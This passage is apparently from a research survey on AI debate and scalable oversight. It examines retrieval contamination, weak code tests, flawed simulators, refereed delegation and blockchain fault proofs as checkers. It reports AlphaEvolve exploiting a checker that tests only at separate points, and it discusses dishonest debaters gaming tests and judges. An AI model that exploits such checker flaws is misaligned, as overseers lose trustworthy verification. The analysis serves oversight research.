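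The system gives each answer a *faithfulness score*, the share of its statements that the retrieved documents support, and a *relevance score*, which measures whether it addresses the question. If the debaters agree and both their answers score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance, the debate ends. Otherwise they continue for up to three rounds, after which a judge model decides from the exchange and the average scores.

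Models do nearly all of the checking. They write the queries, read the documents, split the answers into statements, classify each statement as supported or unsupported, and produce the verdict. Only the arithmetic and the thresholds are fixed rules. A misleading quotation could pass the check by Khan's program, but a quotation's persuasiveness could not affect the result. A model that scores faithfulness offers no such guarantee.

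The mixture of tools did help. The figures below are averages over four sets of 200 claims, with GPT-4o-mini as the debaters.

| Debaters' tools | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.8% |
| Both use Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Both use web search | 62.9% |
| One uses each | 71.0% |

The gain of about 8 points from mixing the tools is unlikely to be due to chance. The strongest competing system, which retrieves its evidence once, before the debate, averaged 68.0%. The 3-point average lead over it could easily be luck, because each set of 200 claims has an uncertainty of about 6 points either way. The lead was 17.5 points with Llama 3.3 70B, but the competing system did slightly worse than Llama answering alone, so it may just work badly with that model.

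Jeong and colleagues found that correct answers had higher faithfulness scores on average than wrong ones, which makes the score useful when the sources are mostly right. But the score belongs to the second test, and an answer that faithfully repeats a false document scores a perfect 1.0.

One of their cases shows how hard the third test is. The benchmark's answer was that the evidence supported a claim about the police department in Fort Myers, Florida, but the web search found recent news that the police chief had died, which refuted the claim. The newer source was apparently better than the benchmark's answer. A judge can't settle a dispute like that by measuring faithfulness, because each side can be faithful to its own source, so the judge has to know what date the question is about.

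### A checker that learned from bad evidence

Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, deliberately put false documents among the sources, which none of these experiments did. They tested an automatic fact-checker with no debaters, in which a search model finds sentences related to a claim and a small classifier reads them and rates the claim's truth. They added fluent but misleading sentences to two large collections of web evidence, five for every claim in the training set.

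| | RAWFC (3 ratings) | LIAR-RAW (6 ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading share of the collection | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| Misleading share of the top results | 6.8–17.4% | 16.7–35.2% |
| Relative loss of F1 | 1.1–15.2% | 11.9–46.9% |

F1 is an accuracy score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The ranges come from varying the search model and the number of results, with one training run for each combination. In the worst case, F1 fell from 0.280 to 0.148. When the researchers later averaged over five runs, F1 on LIAR-RAW also fell by roughly half.

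The misleading sentences were about five times as common in the worst search results as in the collection as a whole, because they dealt with exactly the claims in question. A small share of contaminated text in a corpus is therefore not very reassuring if that text is concentrated on the subject of the debate.

Qazi and colleagues contaminated a third of the evidence used to train the checker in the table, but none of the evidence it read during the test. It still got more claims wrong. In training it had seen misleading evidence paired with correct ratings, so it had probably learned to read evidence badly.

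A checker that has learned to misread evidence may be worse for a debate than a false page in the search results. An honest Bob can answer a false page with a better one. If the checker misreads evidence, the better page may not help, and nothing on it would show Bob what had gone wrong.

Qazi and colleagues propose a filter called GLAD, which takes the top 20 sentences and discards the 10 that differ most from the others in meaning and vocabulary. It removed 70–86% of the misleading sentences, whereas discarding half at random would remove 50%. On LIAR-RAW it recovered 73–80% of the lost F1. On clean evidence it changed F1 by at most 0.012, so a developer could leave it on permanently. An earlier filter with a reported detection rate of 94% against a cruder kind of contamination detected only 27–38% here. GLAD may also perform worse on new kinds of contamination, since the contamination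 in these tests was not designed to evade it.

### One bad document in three

The *GPE* benchmark (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the more familiar problem of false documents reaching the checker while it works. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave four fact-checking methods the same three documents about each of 638 claims, then replaced one, two or all three with misleading ones. The claims covered politics, celebrities, medicine, science, history and everyday matters, and the methods chose one of six ratings for each claim.

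The four methods use the documents differently. In the direct method, a model makes one judgment. RAFTS, the closest to debate, generates one argument for the claim and one against it before a judge decides. SAFE splits the claim into small facts and verifies each one, and STEEL assesses the evidence in several stages. The table averages accuracy over four kinds of contamination.

| Method | Model | 0 of 3 bad | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
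|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.7% | 43.0% | 35.4% | 9.3% |
| RAFTS | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.8% | 40.9% | 35.4% | 19.8% |
| SAFE | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.2% | 31.0% | 24.1% | 3.9% |
| STEEL | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.5% | 40.2% | 35.2% | 18.9% |
| Direct | GPT-5.4 | 50.2% | 40.9% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
| RAFTS | GPT-5.4 | 51.7% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| SAFE | GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 24.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
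| STEEL | GPT-5.4 | 53.9% | 41.4% | 32.8% | 17.8% |

Random guessing among six ratings would be right about 17% of the time. With three bad documents, the direct method and SAFE did much worse, so the documents were misleading them.

The results for RAFTS with GPT-5.4 are discouraging for debate. One bad document lowered the direct method's score by 9 points and RAFTS's by 33, although two good documents were still available. Hedging may explain some of RAFTS's drop. On a set of 355 sub-claims, with one document of the most damaging kind, RAFTS gave exactly the right rating only 10% of the time but scored 56% when near misses earned partial credit. A judge who reads a decent case for each side may settle on "half true". Judges in a two-sided debate can't do that, so the drop there could be smaller. RAFTS also has one system write both arguments, and nobody searches for further evidence. With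 DeepSeek, RAFTS lost no more than the direct method did.

SAFE's poor results also matter for debate, which breaks a claim into small parts too. Breaking up the passport question doesn't help if the checker looks up each part in the same bad documents.

The most damaging documents looked like ordinary reports from credible sources but got a decisive fact wrong. Accuracy with these averaged 19.4% across both models and all contamination levels, compared with 24–30% for the other kinds. STEEL performed well against one of the other kinds, documents containing instructions to the model, but resisting instructions evidently doesn't help a checker notice a wrong date or dose.

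### An opponent needs somewhere else to look

These experiments tested fact-checkers with no opponent, so they don't show how much an honest opponent would help. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They had three copies of a model discuss a question after some had read a false passage. All the copies tried to find the right answer. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote among three copies that had read the same passages but couldn't talk to each other.

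When one copy had read the false passage, discussion was never significantly better than the vote. It was worse by 7 to 12 percentage points on questions of moral judgment, because the misinformed copy sometimes persuaded the others, whereas a vote would have overruled it. When two or three copies had read the passage, discussion often helped, by up to 24 points when the copies voted at the end. Surprisingly, discussion can help even when every copy has read the same false passage, presumably because the copies can still draw on what they learned in training. Their training would not help them with a question about last month's passport delays.

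True information had some advantage over false information in these discussions. On commonsense questions, one copy with a true passage produced 48–81% of the gain that three such copies did, while one misinformed copy produced only 25–28% of the loss that three did. The advantage was smaller on factual questions and absent for one of the three models.

A simple model shows what an adversarial debate would need. Suppose a debater on the wrong side can find a false document that supports them with probability f. The honest opponent can find a good document that contradicts it with probability q, and a judge who sees both prefers the good one with probability s. Suppose also that the judge believes a document nobody contradicts, and rules correctly if there is no false document. The wrong side then wins with probability

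f(1 − qs).

This applies whether Alice is lying or Bob is attacking a true claim, so the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal. Honesty is the better strategy only if f(1 − qs) is below 1/2. The hypothetical example below uses f = 0.6 because debaters look for subjects on which bad sources exist.

| Honest side can find a good source (q) | Judge prefers it (s) | Wrong side wins | Margin for honesty |
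|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 17% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 50% | 33% | 0.34 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | −0.01 |
| 0% | any | 60% | −0.20 |

Debate works tolerably when good sources are easy to reach, even if the judge can't tell which source is better. Improving the judge does little if good sources are hard to reach. With q at 20%, a judge who always recognised the better source would raise the margin only to 0.04.

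A shared corpus pushes q towards zero. If Alice, Bob and the judge all search the same index and get the same outdated page, an honest Bob has no reason to object, and the judge takes his silence as evidence that the claim is sound. In Tool-MAD, two debaters who find the same false statement and report it faithfully can end the debate in the first round, without involving the judge. A shared source creates the same problem as correlated errors among judges, but replacing one of the models wouldn't reduce it.

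### Independent sources, provenance and challenges

The most direct remedy is to have the debaters search different sources. Tool-MAD's 8-point gain from mixing tools is encouraging, but Jeong and colleagues didn't contaminate either source, so the gain may show only that two tools find more information than one. The web and Wikipedia are also less independent than they look, because websites copy Wikipedia and Wikipedia cites websites.

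Counting the documents on each side is misleading when some are copies of others, and outlier filters like GLAD can then do harm. If 19 travel blogs repeat the old waiting time and one new official notice gives the correct one, the notice is the outlier, and the filter would probably discard it.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) gave each document its own agent to try to keep the number of documents supporting an answer from deciding the result. The agents discuss their answers, and another model combines them. The method also handles cases in which conflicting documents are both right. Asked when Michael Jordan was born, one agent might report 1963, for the basketball player, another 1956, for a professor of the same name, and a third 1998, from a false document. The system should keep the first two answers and drop the third.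 On a test of resistance to misinformation, the method beat existing ones by up to 15.8 points. Removing the model that combines the answers lowered the score by 19 points, while removing the later rounds of discussion lowered it by only about 5. Accuracy still fell as false documents began to outnumber the good ones.

Provenance, a record of where a document came from and when, would help a judge recognise copies and old pages. The GPE benchmark includes a map that links 11,313 pieces of evidence to 4,120 publishers, so researchers can trace which claims rest on the same source. The map is intended for future work and hasn't been tested as a defence. The retrieval tool itself would have to record each document's origin, because the most damaging documents in the benchmark's tests were those that appeared to come from a credible source. Even a genuine origin offers limited protection. Qazi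 and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an attacker could insert material into widely used datasets, including copies of Wikipedia, for less than $60.

Debaters could also contest a source directly. If Bob cites the passport page, Alice can object that it is two years old, and the page's date becomes a separate leaf claim. Debate is well suited to this because Alice has a reason to look for the defect and the judge doesn't need to know in advance what to suspect. But checking the date uses up verification budget, and a judge with only one check has to choose between the date and the waiting time.

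A dishonest debater can object to good sources too. If Bob risks nothing by objecting, he can cast doubt on every document Alice produces, and the judge will end up trusting nobody. RLAC's rule for its critic would help here too. The objector would have to name a specific defect, such as a problem with the date, and would lose the point if the check didn't confirm it.

Becker and colleagues found that a one-sentence warning that the passage might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when the copies voted, with no significant loss when the passage was true. Nobody in the experiment was trying to exploit the added suspicion. In an adversarial debate, such a warning would also make a judge more receptive to Bob's unfounded objections, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

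A challenge also needs a better source to cite. If every page about passports copies the same old waiting time, Alice can show that the figure is old but not what the wait is now, so someone has to phone the passport office. Phoning takes longer than a search, so a developer would have to set aside part of the budget for it before the debate begins.

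## Code tests, simulators and re-run computations as checkers

When a claim concerns a computation, the judge can run the computation instead of looking up what somebody wrote about it. This seems to be the safest kind of check, because confident phrasing doesn't change what a program prints, anyone can repeat the run, and running it usually takes few resources.

A run can still mislead the judge if the tests cover too few cases, the simulator differs from the world, or the same computation gives different results on different machines. A run is also worthless as evidence if someone has tampered with the program, its inputs or the record of its output.

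### What passing a weak test is worth

Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 5% of incorrect ones. In the earlier notation, a is 0 and b is 0.05, so the margin in favour of honesty is 0.95, which is excellent. But how much a judge should trust a program that passes also depends on what share of the candidates are correct. The table starts with 1,000 candidates.

| Share of candidates that are right | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Chance that a passing program is right |
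|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 83% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 29% |

The tests are equally good in both rows, but correct programs are so rare on the harder task that the wrong programs that pass outnumber them. For a passing program in the second row to be 90% likely to be correct, the tests would have to pass no more than about 0.23% of wrong programs, which is 22 times stricter.

Generating more candidates doesn't get round this. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that generates N candidates and submits one at random from those that pass. If each candidate passes with probability s, the chance of submitting a right one is

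precision × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where precision is the share of passing candidates that are right. As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches the precision, but it can't go higher. On the harder task, s is 0.069 and the precision is 29%.

| Candidates generated | At least one is right | The submitted one is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 30 | 45% | 26% |
| 100 | 87% | 29% |
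| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 29% |

Beyond about 100 candidate programs, extra computing power doesn't help, because the candidates almost certainly include a correct program but the system can't identify it.

The 5% also depends on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, and used a more thorough set of tests to determine which programs were right. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of their wrong programs that passed. This is probably because a weak model's wrong programs fail on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's handle ordinary inputs and fail on rare ones.

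Checkers that give a score instead of a pass or fail show a similar pattern, and the cause is clearer. A stronger model's right and wrong answers both score higher, so more of its wrong answers exceed a fixed threshold. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference between models disappeared. A developer can't make that adjustment to a test that only passes or fails.

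On easy tasks, a strong model's passing programs may still be more trustworthy than a weaker model's. If a model is right 85% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, a passing program is 95% likely to be right. On a task where the same model is right only 2% of the time, that falls to 6%, if the 31% still applies. Training makes debaters stronger, and developers want to use debate on hard tasks. Both changes tend to raise the rate of wrong acceptances, so a rate measured before training is probably too low afterwards, even if the debaters never look for holes in the tests.

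Systems that look for flaws in a checker tend to find them. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, repeatedly rewrites programs to find mathematical objects that score well on a test. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited checkers that tested a condition only at separate points.

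Suppose a function has to be at least zero everywhere between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is exactly zero at all eleven points, but it is negative everywhere between them. Choosing the test points at random after the function is fixed would catch this function, but would probably miss one that is negative only on one very narrow interval.

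### Dividing a budget between answers and checks

A developer with limited money has to divide it between generating answers and checking them. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, begins with a pilot, usually 32 attempts at each of a set of tasks with known answers. It uses the pilot to estimate how much the tasks vary in difficulty, whether different models fail on the same tasks, and how often the checker errs. It then predicts the success rate of each option on a list and picks the option with the highest.

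Each option specifies which models to use and how many checks to make per candidate, and the budget then determines the number of candidates. If each candidate and each check uses one unit, a budget of 20 units covers ten candidates with one check each or two candidates with nine checks each.

In every setting, some version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best option in hindsight on tasks outside the pilot. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. For example, one experiment drew each verdict from an AI judge chosen at random from eight. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict improved results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by up to 4.8 points. It made almost no difference on a set of mathematics problems, because a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges.

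A strict checker also does harm when there are few candidates. In one experiment, an AI agent fixed 32.5% of a set of software bugs in a single attempt. Discarding patches that an AI checker rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some good patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. SPLIT used no checker with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more. A debate over a single answer is like the case with one attempt, so a strict checker may do more harm there than one would expect from its error rates.

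SPLIT requires a pilot with known answers, and the pilot must resemble the tasks and models the system will handle later. Both requirements are hard to meet in debate, because the most important questions have no known answers and training changes the debaters.

Sometimes the candidates already exist, but the developer can't test them all. In *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, Yang (2026) used a model's uncertainty about the words it wrote to decide which of its programs to test. The budget covered a fifth of the cost of testing everything, and the aim was for as many of the tested programs as possible to be wrong. Yang compared a single cut-off for all programs with separate cut-offs for four groups, sorted by expected testing cost.

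| Task and model | Tested at random | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs, Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 61.0% | 66.1% |
| Short programs, Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| Short programs, GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 24.6% | 38.4% | 30.8% |

The percentages are the shares of tested outputs that were wrong. Separate cut-offs helped with programs because the model's uncertainty predicted errors well in some cost groups and poorly in others. In the most expensive quarter of Qwen3's programs, 71% were wrong, but uncertainty barely indicated which ones. The single cut-off selected 15% of that quarter for testing, and separate cut-offs selected 19%.

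On mathematics with Qwen3, the same method lost 7.6 points. To fix this, Yang tries both methods on a sample with known outcomes and uses separate cut-offs only if they help there. This recovered the loss on mathematics and kept most of the gain on programs.

When checks differ in price, it also matters which answers to start with. Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification*, certify an answer only after it has passed several kinds of check often enough to rule out luck. In their theory, the cost of certifying an answer on one check is proportional to

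price of the check / (pass rate − required pass rate)².

If the required pass rate is 50%, an answer that passes 60% of the time takes 16 times as much checking to certify as one that passes 90% of the time. The method therefore starts with the answers that appear to need the least checking. On 100 school mathematics questions, it certified more answers than methods that divided the checking budget evenly or ignored how much checking each answer needed.

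A certified answer can still be wrong. In that experiment, the check that used the least compute only tested whether there was a readable final answer. The other two had Qwen3-8B solve the problem again, either once or five times, and compared the results. Qwen3-8B had also written the original answers, so a mistake it makes consistently would pass all three checks.

### An opponent who names the failing input

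None of these experiments has an opponent, and a good one would help with both problems. Bob can choose which program to test, since he gains by picking one that is wrong. He can also supply the test, as a critic did earlier when exposing a faulty tree-building program by suggesting one small input the program should have rejected.

On the harder task, 20 correct programs and 49 wrong ones passed the tests. If Bob can name a failing input for 80% of the wrong programs, only about ten of them remain. The chance that a remaining program is correct rises from 29% to 67%, with at most one extra run per program. Adding more random tests would be far less efficient. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, a hundred random tests miss the fault 99% of the time, but Bob needs only one test if he can work out from the code where it fails.

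Choosing test inputs is also a safer role for Bob than writing critiques. If Alice's program is correct, it gives the right output for every valid input, so Bob can't make it fail by choosing a clever one. He can still choose an input that the problem doesn't allow, such as a tree with a negative number of nodes, so the rules have to define which inputs are valid.

He can also dispute what the right output is. Running a program shows that it prints 4 when n = 0, but not that 4 is wrong. For a small input, the judge can often work out the right output by hand. If the program recommends medical treatments, naming one patient narrows the dispute a great deal, but someone still has to know the right treatment for that patient.

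Bob also has to keep up with Alice. As she improves, her wrong programs may fail on rarer inputs, which are harder for him to find. Training both debaters as copies of one model should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model gets better at finding faults as fast as it gets better at hiding them.

### A simulator that had never seen a fall

A simulator lets a judge test claims about the physical world without building anything. But a plan may work only because of a mistake in the simulator, and optimisation tends to find such plans.

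In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a published learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator is a neural network that predicts the robot's next position and movements from its recent ones and the commands it receives. Singh used it to train control programs for walking, then ran these programs in a conventional physics model.

The control programs fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. The simulators had learned from 200 seconds of recorded walking in which the robot never fell, so they had no examples of what leads to a fall. Training had also led the control programs to make movements very different from any in the recording, and the simulators' predictions for these were unreliable. The physics model is also a simulator, which Singh built by hand, and the programs were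 not tested on a real robot. Still, the learned simulators were close to useless as checkers, because they predicted almost no falls for programs that fell every time in a more realistic test.

The usual measures of the simulator's accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem. Singh also took the original developers' simulator, which did produce control programs that made the robot walk, and trained 18 copies of it further on data from the physics model. All 18 became better at predicting the robot's state one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them then produced control programs that mostly failed. The three most accurate simulators by either measure were all among those 13.

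Short-range accuracy measures the simulator on ordinary movements, but training a control program takes the simulator to unusual ones. Irving described the same difference between ordinary questions and the questions debaters ask. The best predictor Singh found was how well a trusted control program walked inside each simulator. That test requires a trusted program, and it may only measure how far each copy had drifted from the original simulator.

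Even a good simulator can be unreliable for close comparisons. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) trained 2,304 control programs in simulation for a small four-legged robot and tried ten of them on the real robot. All ten made it walk in the right direction, as they had in simulation, but the program that was fastest in simulation was only sixth fastest on the real robot.

A judge could therefore trust this simulator to check Alice's claim that her program makes the robot walk, but not a claim that it makes the robot slightly faster than Bob's does. Picking the top scorer out of thousands of programs probably makes this worse, because the winner is likely to be one whose speed the simulator overestimates. Testing the winning program in the real world before accepting it would guard against this, but it uses far more of the budget than another simulation.

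### Finding one wrong step in a million

Some computations are too large for the judge to run. For example, a company that pays someone else to train an AI model may not have the hardware to repeat the work. *Refereed delegation*, a forerunner of the refereed learning described earlier, lets the company pay two providers and repeat only a tiny part of the work if their results differ. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machine learning.

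Suppose the training has a million steps. Both providers start from the same model but report different models at the end. The referee, who may be the customer, asks each for a cryptographic fingerprint of the model after step 500,000. If the fingerprints match, the runs diverged in the second half; otherwise, they diverged in the first. The referee then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each round halves the range, so 20 rounds are enough to reduce a million steps to one (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

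Verde finds the disputed step in fewer rounds by having the providers send more fingerprints each time. If each round divides the range into 100 parts, the dispute shrinks from 1,000,000 steps to 10,000, then to 100, then to 1, which takes three rounds. The fingerprints are so short that sending 100 of them takes almost no bandwidth. The providers have to re-run the disputed stretches to produce the finer fingerprints, but this adds only about 1% to the original work. They also have to store several terabytes of intermediate results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Dividing the range into 20 parts instead reduces the storage to a few hundred gigabytes and raises the extra work to about 5%.

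One training step of a large model is still a lot of computation, so Verde narrows the dispute further.

1. Each provider lists the operations in the step, such as matrix multiplications, with fingerprints of what went into each and what came out.
2. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
3. If the providers disagree about which operation belongs there or what its inputs were, the referee can settle that from the program and the earlier fingerprints.
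4. If they agree on the inputs but not the output, the referee runs that one operation.

This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

The method avoids several problems of debates in ordinary language. The program fixes every step, so a dishonest provider can't choose a convenient way to divide up the argument. The method also removes the obfuscated arguments problem, because the honest provider can find where the other went wrong by comparing fingerprints, without needing to understand the error.

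The method still needs at least one honest provider. If both give wrong results that differ, the referee rejects one and accepts the other. If both give the same wrong result, there is no dispute, so the referee never checks it. Arun and colleagues warn that this could happen without collusion, for instance if both providers rent machines in the same data centre.

### When honest machines disagree

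Refereed delegation assumes that two honest providers always get exactly the same result. On ordinary hardware they often don't, because computers round after each operation and the order of the operations affects the rounding.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and different models split them differently.

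Even a tiny rounding difference produces a completely different fingerprint. The referee would then find a "wrong" step where nobody had cheated, run it on a third machine, and rule against whichever honest provider's rounding differed from that machine's. This wrong rejection would be systematic, because the same machines would produce it every time.

If the referee ignored small differences, a dishonest provider could make a small error in the same direction at every step, as Alice did with the contract clauses. Arun and colleagues instead remove the differences with a library called RepOps, which fixes the order in which the terms of each sum are added. Multiplying two matrices involves many separate sums. RepOps lets a machine compute different sums at the same time, but the machine has to add the terms within each sum one after another. The library also fixes the random numbers used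 in training.

This makes the work slower. Training a model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on one fast processor and 374% longer on an older one. Paying two providers also doubles the cost, but Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the cost of the original computation. A full cryptographic proof costs at least 10,000 times as much. The bigger limitation is that RepOps works only when each provider uses a single processor, and companies train large models on thousands.

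### The right instruction on the wrong data

Some blockchain networks already settle disputes this way with real money at stake. Optimism is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than the Ethereum blockchain and posts the results there. If someone disputes a result, the two sides narrow the disagreement to a single computer instruction, and a program on Ethereum runs that instruction. Base's *fault proof* page describes the same process for a related network.

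Auditors found ways to make the final step give the wrong verdict, even though it checks only a single instruction. Mofi described the faults in *Upgrade Proposal #10* in August 2024, on behalf of the company that develops Optimism's software. In one, anyone could trigger a calculation whose result went into a data store that the final step reads. An attacker who deliberately paid for too little computing could make that calculation fail, and the system could then save the error over a correct result. The final instruction would run correctly on wrong data, and the wrong side could win.

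Another fault was in the question being checked rather than the data. An attacker could defeat a correct claim about the result for block 13 of the chain with a valid computation that ran on to block 14. The auditors also found that the program on Ethereum carried out one instruction incorrectly, though they considered that fault minor.

Nobody had exploited any of these faults. While the developers fixed them, Optimism allowed only a trusted party to post results. Similar problems have turned up since. Optimism's *Vulnerability disclosure* describes a fault in how data reached the final stage, and its *Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* describes inputs that were too large to load when the final step needed them.

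The final step is trustworthy only if it receives the right data and the right question, and both depend on software that can have faults. Optimism assumes that such faults exist and relies on safeguards outside the dispute. Monitors look for wrong verdicts, a delay gives people time to act before money moves, and a council can cancel a dispute that ended wrongly. An attacker must also deposit about 300 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and loses it if the attack fails.

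These safeguards would be hard to copy in AI debate. A debater in training loses only one game's reward when a trick fails, and it can try again in thousands of other games. Optimism's monitors can recognise a wrong verdict because they can run the whole computation themselves, which the judge in an AI debate usually can't do.
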